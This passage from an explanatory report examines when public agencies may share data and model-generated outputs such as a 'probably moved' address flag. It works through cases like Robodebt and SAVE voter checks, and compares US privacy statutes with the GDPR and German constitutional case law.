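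Each office left the check to somebody else. Brian Broderick, who runs the DHS division responsible for SAVE, said it was up to states to decide what to do with a result. The Texas secretary of state's office said it was not an investigative agency and passed the names to the counties. DHS also refers flagged voters for possible criminal investigation, so a citizen with an out-of-date record could face an investigation, not just a letter. A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026, but the Supreme Court lifted the block on 25 September while the case continues.

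### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency pays benefits by the fortnight and reduces them if the claimant earned money in that fortnight. In 2015 it began a scheme, which Australians called Robodebt, that compared what claimants had reported with their yearly income from the tax office. If the two did not match and the claimant did not supply payslips, software calculated the person's fortnightly earnings by spreading the yearly income evenly over the year.

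A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, claim benefits for the other half and correctly report no income. The tax office would correctly record A$13,000 for the year. The software would spread this over 26 fortnights at A$500 each, flag A$6,500 as hidden income and send the student a bill for overpaid benefits.

The Australian government conceded in 2019 that it could not lawfully raise a welfare debt by averaging a person's annual income across fortnights, as its Robodebt scheme had done. A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people, and a royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". The software used simple division, although people sometimes describe Robodebt as an AI failure. The tax data were accurate, but they covered a whole year and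 the welfare agency needed to know each person's income for each fortnight. A learned model might have estimated fortnightly income better, but the agency would still have been billing people based on an estimate.

### People who stay away

In all three cases, the people harmed had been flagged. Sharing can also change how people who are on no list behave. Some of these changes are welcome, as when a parent who knows that HMRC looks at travel data reports a move abroad sooner. But people who qualify for help, or owe tax, may avoid the producing institution because they fear who else might see their details.

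Surveys suggest that this fear is common. In a 2018 Urban Institute survey of adults in immigrant families, about one in seven said that they or a relative had avoided a benefits programme for fear of harming a future application for permanent residence. They feared a proposed immigration rule rather than data sharing, and people may misjudge or misreport their own reasons.

Better evidence comes from what people did. Between 2008 and 2013 the US government rolled out Secure Communities, a program that checked the fingerprints of anyone local police arrested against immigration records. Counties joined at different times, so the economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang could compare those that had the program with those that did not yet have it. They found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to sign up for food stamps and subsidised health insurance, especially if they lived with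 noncitizens. These citizens could not be deported, and the program used fingerprints from arrests, not benefit files. The study measures a general fear of deportation, so it cannot show how much a particular exchange of benefit data would add. But it suggests that people may not distinguish between agencies that share data and agencies that do not.

Projections are the weakest evidence, though they give the largest numbers. After the US tax service agreed in April 2025 to help ICE find people's addresses, the Budget Lab at Yale estimated that the government could lose about $313 billion in tax over ten years as unauthorised immigrants stopped paying. The estimate depends heavily on how many people the researchers assumed would stop, and they had no tax returns from after the agreement to test it against.

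British ministers have acted on this worry without waiting for anyone to measure the effect. The body that held patient data for the English health service used to give the Home Office the addresses of people it was looking for. In 2018, after a parliamentary committee objected that patients would stop seeking care, the government restricted the practice to serious criminal cases. The immigration agency wants something similar from the health agency, but it would receive predicted addresses instead of recorded ones.

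Even a small drop in enrolment could outweigh the benefit of sharing. If a health agency with 500,000 enrolees gives the immigration agency 1,000 addresses, and 1% of enrolees let their cover lapse as a result, the health agency loses five people for every address it supplied.

### Five questions before release

The health agency can now ask the same five questions about each request. It should write down the answers, because a later official may want to know why the agency agreed.

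1. What does the requester need to decide, and about whom? A named person in danger is a much better reason than a general wish for complete data. The election office can say that it wants to update its roll. The tenant-screening firm only wants something to sell.

2. How often will the output be right in the new use? The requester should estimate how common the thing is among the people it will check and do the sum above. If it can't, it should test the output on a few hundred cases first and investigate them by hand. HMRC did this properly, and then changed the process it had tested.

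3. What happens to someone if it is wrong, and can they get it corrected? The health agency wastes a stamp, but the voter may lose a vote. Correction can be harder than it sounds. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes a new watchlist system whose users could not correct an entry themselves. They had to report it to whoever owned the original data, but there was no proper channel for doing so, and managers had told staff to leave personal details out of their reports. The regulator found that inaccurate information had led to travellers being wrongly held for extra checks.

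4. Who will stop dealing with the producing institution if they hear about it? The agency should assume that they will hear. The immigration agency's request does worst here.

5. Would something less revealing do the job? The health agency could post the election office's notices to the predicted addresses itself, so that voters could reply and the office would never see the list. It could also answer questions about one person at a time. For citizenship checks, the Bipartisan Policy Center suggests adapting a Social Security system that states already use to verify new voters, although Congress would have to change the law.

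Based on these answers, the agency should refuse the firm, refuse the immigration agency's request for the whole list, and offer to post notices for the election office. If the immigration agency asks about a named person suspected of a serious crime, the answer might be different, because the need is stronger and fewer people would be frightened off. The agency would still have to tell the immigration agency that the address is a prediction.

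## Checking which legal limits follow an output: the United States

The five questions call for judgment, but the law may settle some of the requests the health agency receives. It may forbid a release the agency would have allowed, or let someone else obtain the "probably moved" list after the agency has refused to share it. The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so staff must check separate rules for each kind of information and each kind of holder. For each rule, they need to know whether it covers the output as well as the records behind it, and whether it also binds the recipient.

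### The Privacy Act and what counts as a record

The U.S. Code's *Privacy Act of 1974* binds federal agencies and defines a record as any information about an individual that an agency maintains with a name or other identifier attached. The person need not have supplied the information, and it need not be true, so a stored prediction can be a record. Courts disagree about borderline cases, and the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* (2020) sorts their definitions into three groups. Some courts accept anything linked to a person's identifying details, some ask only that the information be "about" the person, and the strictest require it to reflect a personal quality or characteristic. The looser tests easily cover a flag that someone has probably moved, and a fraud score would probably pass all three.

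The Act also protects outputs that repeat what is in a record. The Department of Justice's *Conditions of Disclosure to Third Parties* cites a 2005 case, *Jacobs v. National Drug Intelligence Center*, in which an agency took damaging information from a protected record and put it into a new document. The appeals court held that the new document was protected too. Under that reasoning, an agency could not avoid the Act by releasing only a language model's summary of a case file.

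But most of the Act applies only to a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by name or identifying number. A map that officers search by neighbourhood may fall outside this definition if nobody uses it to look people up by name. The Act also defines an individual as a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, which leaves out many of the people an immigration agency is looking for.

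The Act's limits often do not follow a record when it is shared. A federal agency that receives a record must follow the Act, but under its own published purposes. A state office or a company usually has no duties under the Act unless it runs the system for a federal agency or takes part in one of the matching programmes described below. Barnes and Bernstein (2026), in *The "Routine Use" Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974*, warn that records can lose protection even when they are sent to Congress or the National Security Council.

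A federal agency must make reasonable efforts to ensure that a record is accurate before sending it outside the federal government, but not before sending it to another federal agency. The receiving agency must keep its records accurate enough to be fair to the people it makes decisions about, but criminal law enforcement agencies can exempt many of their files from this requirement.

### Routine use and the test of compatibility

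An agency may not disclose a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies. The most flexible exception, "routine use", allows disclosure for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record. To create a routine use, the agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, stating who will get the records and why, then waits 30 days for comments. Barnes and Bernstein point out that the agency must consider the comments but need not answer them or notify people whose data it already holds. A routine use permits disclosure but does not require it, so an official can still refuse.

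The leading case on compatibility is *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service*, which the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, decided in 1989. Wasson (1990) describes the facts in *Privacy Law*. Stephen Britt was a Marine Corps reserve officer who worked as an investigator for the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS). Police found grenades and ammunition at the home of one of his subordinates, along with requisition forms that both men had signed. The Naval Investigative Service investigated whether Britt should face charges. Before it reached a conclusion, one of its agents told the INS, Britt's civilian employer, about the investigation, sure that the agency would want to know. Britt faced no charges, and the Marines later promoted him.

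The navy relied on a routine use that allowed disclosure to "federal regulatory agencies with investigative units". It also argued that one of its published purposes for keeping such files was judging people's suitability for employment. The court held that the purpose that counted was the navy's reason for gathering this information about this man, which was to decide whether to discipline or prosecute him. It required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the reason for collecting the information and the reason for disclosing it, so relevance to the recipient was not enough.

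This approach suits AI outputs fairly well. An agency does not exactly collect a prediction, but a court could ask why it ran the model on a particular person. For the "probably moved" flag, the agency ran the model because a letter was returned. A general statement that the agency uses data "to support program integrity" would not change that reason.

Other courts may be less demanding. In a case about giving information to a postal union, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suggested that in ordinary usage a disclosure is compatible if it "would not actually frustrate the purposes for which the information was gathered". It later said in *Ames v. Department of Homeland Security* that it had still not settled what "compatible" means. Its view matters because anyone suing under the Privacy Act can do so in Washington.

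Sharing the health agency's flag may fail even the looser test. If it frightened enrolees away, it would undermine the purpose for which the agency collected their addresses. A judge would want evidence of this deterrent effect, and might find the Secure Communities study too general.

Agencies can avoid the question of compatibility in several ways. Wasson notes that the navy would probably have acted lawfully if the INS had first requested Britt's file in writing for law enforcement. The Act's exception for such requests has no compatibility test. The exception for sharing within an agency has none either, and only requires that the employee need the record for official duties. The "agency" here is the whole cabinet department, so one part of DHS can pass a record to another even if their purposes do not converge. Many agencies have also published a routine use for any record that indicates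 a possible violation of law, and courts have regularly upheld disclosures under it.

AI could make that last route much wider. In *Covert v. Harrington*, a trial court held that the Energy Department could not rely on this kind of routine use to send employees' security questionnaires to prosecutors, because the questionnaires did not show a violation on their face. A model that scores every file for fraud would produce records that indicate a possible violation on their face, even when the underlying forms do not. If courts accept the score as enough, an agency could create the legal ground for a disclosure by running a model.

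People harmed by a breach of the Act also struggle to get a remedy. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had told the Social Security Administration that he had HIV when he applied for disability benefits, but had not told the aviation regulator. Investigators then compared the details of about 45,000 pilots with Social Security files. The trial court found that the Transportation Department had broken the Act by sharing the pilots' details, because nothing in its records suggested that the pilots had violated any law. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the Act compensates only financial loss, and Cooper had claimed only emotional distress.

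Courts can also stop unlawful sharing, but this is often slow. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled in October 2026 that the government's personnel office had unlawfully disclosed millions of employee records to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The ruling came more than a year after DOGE arrived at the office in early 2025, and the court has yet to decide the remedy. To stop sharing before a final ruling, challengers generally have to show irreparable harm. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that nonprofits failed to show this, so the judge let HHS go ahead with a plan to share aid recipients' data with other agencies, including DHS.

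### The computer matching rules

In 1988 Congress added rules for "matching programs", in which agencies compare computer files to check who qualifies for federal benefits or to recover money. Unusually, these rules cover the output directly. An agency may not cut, suspend or refuse someone's benefits because of "information produced by such matching program" until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them time to contest it (30 days unless the programme has its own period). An agency's data integrity board, made up of senior officials, can waive the verification for a narrow class of very reliable payment data, but not the notice.

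Verification means investigating the particular person. Where income is at issue, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person had access to it, and when. The last requirement addresses what went wrong in Robodebt. HMRC would also have broken these rules by stopping child benefit payments as soon as it opened a case.

State and local agencies that receive federal records for a matching program must also follow the same steps. The source agency and the recipient must sign an agreement that limits copying and further disclosure, and the source agency must stop supplying records if it has reason to believe the recipient is breaking the rules.

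The 1988 rules exempt matching by criminal law enforcement agencies that are gathering evidence about named people in an investigation already under way. They also exempt foreign counterintelligence matches, some tax matches, and comparisons in which an agency uses only its own files. The rules' definition of matching leaves out even more, because apart from federal payroll and personnel files it covers only benefits and related debts. An agency that compares a list of insurance enrolees with immigration files to find people to deport is not checking anyone's benefits, so under these rules it appears to owe the enrolees neither verification nor notice, even though a wrong address on a deportation list can do more damage than a wrong benefit decision.

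The government has also relaxed the paperwork for Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that checks payments against databases. The Office of Management and Budget's *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025) set the conditions for a four-year waiver of matching agreements. The Treasury Secretary authorised the waivers on 3 September 2025, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025). People listed in the databases keep their protection, because agencies must still verify results, notify people, publish notice of the match and sign a simpler data-sharing agreement that restricts redisclosure. But the simpler agreement's minimum terms omit some of what the statute requires, including an assessment of how accurate the records are, so agencies lose a reason to find out how often the databases are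 wrong.

### Health records that lose protection and health records that keep it

HIPAA's privacy rule covers identifiable health information that a health plan, a provider or certain others "created or received", so a score or flag that an insurer creates about a member usually has the same protection as the claims it is based on. But the rule applies only to those organisations and the contractors that handle information for them. When a patient authorises a release to anyone else, the form must include a warning that the recipient may pass the information on and that HIPAA may no longer protect it.

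In 2024 HHS tried to extend one purpose limit. Its rule required police and some others who requested records that might concern reproductive care to sign a statement that they would not use the records to investigate or punish people for lawful care. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule nationwide in June 2025.

Records from addiction treatment programmes have stronger protection under Part 2 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Congress passed the underlying laws in the early 1970s because people would not seek treatment if it could lead to their arrest. Nobody may use these records to bring charges against the patient, or in civil proceedings against them, without the patient's consent or a special court order. This applies to whoever holds the records, and a programme that shares them with the patient's consent must include a notice of the restrictions.

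In 2020 Congress decided that Part 2 made ordinary medical care too difficult. A patient can now give one general consent, after which doctors and insurers may mostly share the records as HIPAA allows. The ban on using the records against the patient remains. This is a good model for an output that several offices need, because it makes sharing easier while still limiting use.

Part 2 protects AI outputs less well than records. If a doctor outside the treatment programme writes a note about discussing addiction with a patient, Part 2 does not cover the note merely because it mentions treatment. A hospital's AI summary might draw on both that note and a letter from the programme, and staff would find it hard to tell which sentences are restricted. Part 2 would not cover a prediction of addiction based on pharmacy purchases, because no treatment programme supplied any of the data.

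### Laws that protect an analysis

Some federal laws protect conclusions more strongly than the facts behind them. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on plane crashes and other accidents, but no part of a report may serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The Board's rules separate its analysis and findings of cause from its investigators' factual reports, which a court may admit. Lawyers can therefore use the measurements but must hire an expert to explain what they mean. This keeps the investigators out of disputes over compensation without keeping their work secret. The protection does not cover criminal trials.

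The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses of medical errors that hospitals prepare for outside safety organisations. A patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain these analyses, and they usually stay privileged even after disclosure. The Act does not protect the patient's medical record. Disputes arise over documents that serve two purposes. The supreme courts of Kentucky, in 2014, and Florida, in 2017, held that hospitals could not use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law already required them to make. An institution that wants to protect an analysis should therefore create it separately from the records it has to keep anyway.

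NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System relies less on secrecy rules than on who holds the reports. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier, but their warning had stayed within their company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked pilots to report errors, but many did not trust a regulator that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976. Its staff remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, so there is soon no record of who reported left to subpoena. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement, and it waives penalties for many accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days. These protections do not cover reports of crimes and accidents. NASA says it has received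 more than two million reports and has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Airlines run similar programmes but may keep records that can be traced to employees. After a Comair flight crashed in Kentucky in 2006, a federal court ordered the airline to give reports from its programme to the families suing it. This suggests that removing names works better than promising to protect them. Removing names would not help the health agency much, because a list of new addresses is useless without them.

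Statistical agencies have to keep names for longer, so they depend on the law. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) of 2002 covers information that people or companies give an agency under a promise to use it only for statistics. No one may use that information in identifiable form to make a decision about the person, and an employee or agent who wilfully discloses it can face five years in prison. Congress had reason to be strict, because in 1991 government lawyers had concluded that the federal energy statistics office must give companies' data to antitrust enforcers.

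Such protection can fail, as it did for the census. In March 1942 Congress lifted the confidentiality of census data for war purposes. The Census Bureau had already been producing tables of where Japanese Americans lived, which helped the army plan their removal from the West Coast. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, who study the history of the census, later found that in 1943 the bureau had also given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The later law on census confidentiality is strict, but Congress could suspend it too.

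The bureau has also supplied revealing tables without breaking confidentiality. In 2002 and 2003 it gave homeland security officials counts of people of Arab ancestry by city and postcode. The tables named nobody, so the law allowed the bureau to share them, though the people counted might well have objected to the use. After the news came out, the bureau tightened its rules on such requests. A predicted share of "moved" households for each neighbourhood would raise the same problem.

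### Federal rules on AI outputs

Federal AI policy regulates outputs mainly by how officials use them. The "principal basis" test, under which DHS classed ELITE as not high-impact, comes from the White House budget office, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Under that test, the same flag could be high-impact when it triggers an arrest but low-impact when it triggers a letter. By April 2026, federal agencies had to stop using high-impact systems that lacked minimum safeguards. Early in 2026, FedScoop reported that ICE was using its face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, before finishing the required impact assessment. FedScoop also reported that DHS updated its inventory in July, months after the deadline, to record its safeguards, which suggests the policy was still in force.

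FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* describes a January 2025 DHS directive that forbids staff to share AI outputs with third parties for uses that violate the law or government policy. The directive also forbids them to make an AI output the sole basis for an arrest, a fine or a refusal of benefits. According to CDO Magazine's *6 AI Uses Prohibited for Homeland Security Employees* (2025), it covers all AI at the department, including national security systems.

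The ban on sharing covers only uses that another law or policy already forbids, and it binds the DHS employee who shares the output, not the person who receives it. The sole-basis rule is more useful to the health agency because it could cover an output that DHS received from someone else. But an officer who sees an address with no sign that a model predicted it would not know that the rule applied.

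It is unclear whether the directive still binds DHS staff. The Biden administration issued it days before leaving office, and a department can change its own directives without asking Congress. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies* records that a 2023 directive, which barred officers from relying on face recognition alone in civil enforcement, disappeared from the DHS website in February 2025. Removing a directive from the website does not repeal it, but makes it harder for outsiders to hold the department to it. A producing institution should ask DHS to confirm in writing that the January 2025 directive still applies, and should not rely on that directive as its only safeguard.

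### The law that applies to "probably moved"

Suppose the health agency's programme is part of Medicaid. The agency belongs to a state, so the Privacy Act's general rules do not bind it, but federal Medicaid rules do. They limit disclosure to purposes directly connected with running the programme. They protect names, addresses and the "agency evaluation of personal information", which should include a flag from the agency's own model. Anyone given access must be subject to comparable standards of confidentiality. These rules are more useful here than HIPAA because they cover the output and are meant to give it some protection after release.

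| Recipient | Limit on the health agency's release | Limit on the recipient afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing contractor | Medicaid rules allow it, since the letters concern enrolment | HIPAA, as the agency's contractor |
| Federal health department | Reporting duties under Medicaid | Privacy Act, for citizens and permanent residents |
| Election office | Medicaid rules probably forbid sending the list without consent | Federal voter registration law |
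| Fusion centre | Medicaid rules allow little beyond investigations connected with the programme | Part 23, for anything stored as criminal intelligence |
| Immigration agency | Medicaid rules forbid sending the list for immigration enforcement | Privacy Act, for citizens and permanent residents, with free sharing inside DHS |
| Tenant-screening firm | The applicant's consent, if valid | Fair Credit Reporting Act |

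The health agency therefore has a legal basis for refusing the immigration agency, but the federal health department (HHS) may hold the same addresses. *Data Without Due Process* (Majeski, 2026) quotes an immigration statute, 8 U.S.C. 1360(b), that requires federal agencies to give immigration authorities, on request, "any information in any records" about the identity and location of noncitizens. A predicted address is information about location, so the statute seems to cover the output as fully as the record. Majeski notes that twenty states sued in July 2025 over the sharing of Medicaid data. That December, Judge Vince Chhabria allowed HHS to give ICE addresses and other basic details from those states, but not the rest of the Medicaid files. To keep a prediction from ICE, the health agency should leave it out of the address field in its federal reports, if the reporting rules allow.

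Under the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, the election office generally cannot remove a voter for moving away unless the voter confirms the move in writing, or ignores a notice and then does not vote in two federal general elections. This protects a voter who is wrongly flagged as having moved, even if the word "probably" was dropped from the flag. But the Act also opens most records of how an office maintains its roll to public inspection, including the names and addresses of people who were sent notices. If the office used the health agency's list, it might have to disclose who was on it, and so who had public health insurance.

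The health agency's offer to post the notices itself avoids this, although staff would need to check that Medicaid rules allow a mailing for the election office. More simply, the agency can include a voter registration form in the second renewal letter, since the 1993 Act already requires public assistance offices to distribute these forms with renewal and change-of-address forms. An enrolee who has moved can then register at the new address without the election office seeing the flag.

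## Checking which legal limits follow an output: Europe

If the health agency were in the European Union, it would have one main law to check, the GDPR, instead of many. The GDPR would also apply to an election office or a tenant-screening firm that obtained the "probably moved" list. The main exceptions are police and prosecutors, who have their own directive, and national security, which EU law leaves to each country. The GDPR covers only personal data, so staff must first check whether the output is personal data.

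### Is a prediction personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data in much the same words as the OECD. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation binds national courts, at first interpreted personal data in a way that might exclude some AI outputs. In *YS* (2014), people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the memos in which officials had analysed their cases. The court held that the facts about an applicant in a memo were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access lets people check information about themselves and have it corrected, which an applicant cannot do with a legal analysis.

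*Nowak* (2017) makes it hard for an agency to argue that a model's conclusion also counts as analysis. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, because opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to the person. The predicted address is linked to the enrolee in all three ways, because it is about the enrolee, the agency made it to reach the enrolee, and it determines where the letter goes.

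*Nowak* also held that a candidate cannot use the right of correction to improve wrong answers, because the script accurately records what the candidate wrote. It would be a weak reply for the health agency to tell an enrolee who has not moved that the flag accurately records what the model predicted, because the agency keeps the flag as a claim about where the person lives rather than as a record of how the model performed.

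The third case concerns data without names. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors and sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. People complained that the Board had never told them about the transfer. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually known as *EDPS v SRB*, held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that cannot realistically work out who the people are. But the Board still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the data.

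So if the health agency gave a contractor a list of codes and flags and kept the key, the contractor might have no duties under the GDPR, but the agency would still have to name the contractor to its enrolees. If the contractor passed the list to someone able to identify the people on it, the data would be personal again. This matters little for the three requests, because a home address identifies a household without a key. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, but EU governments' negotiating position leaves the definition unchanged.

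### The compatibility test

Once an output counts as personal data, Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five things to consider before using it for a new purpose. The table shows how they apply to two of the requests.

| Factor | The election office wants notices posted to the new addresses | The immigration agency wants the list |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Some, since both need a letter to arrive | None beyond the address |
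| Context of collection, including the relationship with the person | Enrolees would probably not be surprised by official post | Enrolees had to give their details to keep their health cover |
| Nature of the data | An address that also reveals public health insurance | The same |
| Possible consequences | A notice to throw away or answer | Arrest and removal, perhaps of the wrong person |
| Safeguards | The agency posts the notices and keeps the list | None after the transfer |

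The immigration agency's request clearly fails, and the election office's probably passes. Removing voters from the roll would be a different purpose and would need its own assessment.

How well the test works in practice is disputed. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, call the GDPR's version of purpose limitation "rather toothless" because the organisation that wants to reuse the data does the assessment itself, the criteria are vague, and no assessment is necessary if the person consents. They add that after several stages of reuse, data can be used for something far from its original purpose. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, think courts can read Article 6(4) strictly enough to restrain companies. They doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to be a purpose, and treat training, validating and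 applying a model as separate stages, any of which may change the purpose. For example, a shop that collected addresses to deliver parcels changes the purpose when it uses them to train a model that recommends products. This is a useful way to read the rule, but it does not answer the objection that the shop assesses its own reuse of the data.

Under Article 6(4), a government can also avoid the test by passing a law that authorises an incompatible use, if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, such as security, crime prevention or taxation. For an institution whose mandate is set by law, the important question is therefore often whether that law is proportionate, which the five factors were not written to decide.

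The UK went further in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which moved the five factors into a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR and added a list of purposes that are automatically compatible. These include responding to emergencies, detecting crime, protecting vulnerable people and assessing tax. One entry covers requests from a public body that states it needs the data for a legally authorised task serving one of several public interests. If a request fits, the holder does not have to weigh its consequences under the compatibility test, but the sharing must still be lawful and fair, and the data accurate. Ministers can add to the list by regulation.

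The 2025 Act also compares a new use with the purposes for which "the controller", meaning the organisation now using the data, collected them. An immigration office that obtains a flag in order to find someone has arguably collected it for that purpose, so using it that way is not a change of purpose. The health agency's purpose would limit what the health agency does with the flag, but not what the immigration office does with it. Anyone sending an output to a British recipient should therefore write the permitted uses into the agreement rather than rely on the statute.

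The EU's own reform would change less. The Commission's 2025 proposal would keep the compatibility test and confirm that reuse for archives, research and statistics is exempt from it. But its definition of research includes work with a commercial aim, so a company could describe training a scoring model as research. Governments and the European Parliament have yet to agree on a final text.

### When the police hold the data

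Directive 2016/680 sets the rules for police, prosecutors and other bodies that deal with crime. Under Article 4(2), one of these bodies may reuse data collected for a different criminal-justice purpose, even by a different force, if a law authorises the new use and the use is necessary and proportionate. The five factors do not apply. Article 9 allows data to be used outside criminal justice only if a law authorises it, and the GDPR then usually applies. The directive therefore lets police forces share outputs fairly freely with each other but makes it harder to share them with a housing office.

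Article 7 of the directive contains a rule that the GDPR lacks and that suits predictions well. Police must distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. When they send data to another authority, they must also include, as far as possible, the information it needs to judge how accurate and reliable the data are. In the Boston gang case, such a rule would have required the fusion centre to send the points and their meaning along with the word "verified". Article 7 would not bind the health agency, which is not a police body, but the agency could copy the rule into its agreements.

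### The German test

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has developed a precise test, called "hypothetical recollection", for deciding whether one authority may use data that another has gathered. The second authority may use the data only if the constitution would let it collect them again for its own purpose by similarly intrusive means. Suppose police tap a phone to prevent a bombing and overhear that a neighbour is working while claiming benefits. The constitution would not let a welfare office tap phones to catch a benefit cheat, so the police may not give the office that information.

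The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016) set out the test in a case about the federal police's covert powers against terrorism. The court's *Bavarian Protection of the Constitution Act* (2022) applied it to an intelligence service that shares information with other bodies. Together they give the following steps.

1. Ask who will use the data, and for what. The authority that collected them may generally use them as a lead in a new investigation if it is doing the same task and protecting the same legal interests, such as people's lives. Any use by another authority is a change of purpose.

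2. Find the statute. A change of purpose needs its own legal basis, separate from the one for collecting the data.

3. Look at how the state got the data. Information from a covert microphone needs a much weightier new purpose than information from a form.

4. Imagine that the data did not exist. Would the constitution allow the receiving authority to gather them for its own purpose by equally intrusive means? This concerns what a legislature could permit, so the recipient need not actually have the power.

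5. Look for a concrete reason in the individual case. For most police data, a specific lead is enough, and the recipient need not prove the danger all over again. For data from bugged homes or hacked devices, there must be a new danger as serious and specific as the first had to be.

The 2022 judgment made the last two steps stricter for intelligence services, because they watch people long before any danger exists. Such a service may give information to police only to protect something as important as life or liberty, and only if there is at least an identifiable danger. This rule covers "information derived therefrom" as well as the original data, so it also protects a score that a service calculates from its surveillance. The rule applies even if the service learned the fact by less intrusive means. The court also sets a higher bar for recipients that can act on the information, so an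 agency that can arrest people should find it harder to get a flag than one that only studies trends.

The judges do not apply the test mechanically, which leaves room for argument in close cases, but they do expect documentation. In *Constitutional complaint challenging the sharing of personal data* (2022), the Federal Constitutional Court found the federal law on intelligence sharing unconstitutional, partly because it did not require officials to properly document each transfer and its legal basis.

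### What the German court added for automated analysis

The test protects data according to how the state collected them, which is not enough if software can be used to infer something sensitive from harmlessly collected data. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) addressed this problem in a case about police in Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse's police had bought Palantir's Gotham software, which linked their case files, phone records and other data. About 2,100 people had access, and they used it in around 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of those, the police were trying to prevent future offences, and the law did not require a specific danger.

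The court reasoned that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the linking of records, which limited how much the state could learn. Software removes that limit, so an analysis can interfere with people's rights more than the original collection did, and the state must justify it separately. How strong the justification must be depends mainly on how much data the software uses and what it does with them. A simple search for matches interferes little, while machine judgments about particular people, such as how dangerous someone is, are especially serious. Police may use self-learning systems only with special safeguards, since even experts may find the results hard to check.

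The court found both states' laws unconstitutional because they let police run far-reaching analyses without requiring a specific enough danger. It struck down Hamburg's rule, which nobody had yet used, and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

The judgment also means that data another authority collected remain subject to the rules on changed purposes after they are merged into the user's own system, so somebody has to label where they came from. The court did not decide whether Hesse and Hamburg did this, because the complainants had not argued the point fully enough. GFF, a German civil rights group that brought the case, says Hamburg did not mark the origin of the data at all. If so, officers there could not have applied the test.

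### "Probably moved" under the German test

Suppose a German immigration authority asked the health agency for the whole list. Because it is a different authority, the purpose would change and the transfer would need a statute. But the agency got the addresses by unintrusive means, from forms and returned post. An immigration authority could also write to someone and ask for an address, or look in the residents' register that German towns keep. An ordinary address therefore passes the fourth step easily, and here the test protects enrolees less than the GDPR's five factors do. The court designed the test mainly for wiretaps and hidden microphones.

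The fifth step does more, because a case for one named person who must leave the country does not justify releasing data on thousands of others, including citizens. German social law similarly lets benefit offices give the police or immigration authorities a person's address on request in an individual case. The recipient may use the address only for the purpose for which it was requested.

The 2023 judgment might also help the enrolees, although it concerned the police and a court would have to extend it. The model infers a new address for a particular person, which is more than a match. The judges also noted that strict conditions on how the state uses new knowledge make the interference less serious. A model whose output can only trigger a second letter hardly intrudes on anyone. If the law let immigration officers use the same output, running the model would be a more serious intrusion,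 even for enrolees whose flags the agency never shared. On this reasoning, the health agency needs the limit on sharing to justify having the model at all.

The Federal Constitutional Court's later *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) held that the police must in principle delete data once the case for which they collected them is over, unless the data have meanwhile produced a specific new lead. The health agency could also protect people by following this rule. It would delete each flag when the enrolee answered the second letter, and nobody could demand the flag after that.

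German lawmakers have been slower to set limits than to grant powers. According to a Bundestag paper, the federal government presented bills on 29 April 2026 that would allow automated analysis by the federal police forces, biometric searches of the internet and the training of AI models on personal data. GFF (2026) objects that the police could give personal data to private companies for that training. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach 2026) argues that the bills do nothing to stop officers from searching through everyone to find one suspect. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislators make so little use of the options the court gave them in 2023, especially limits on which databases the software may search.

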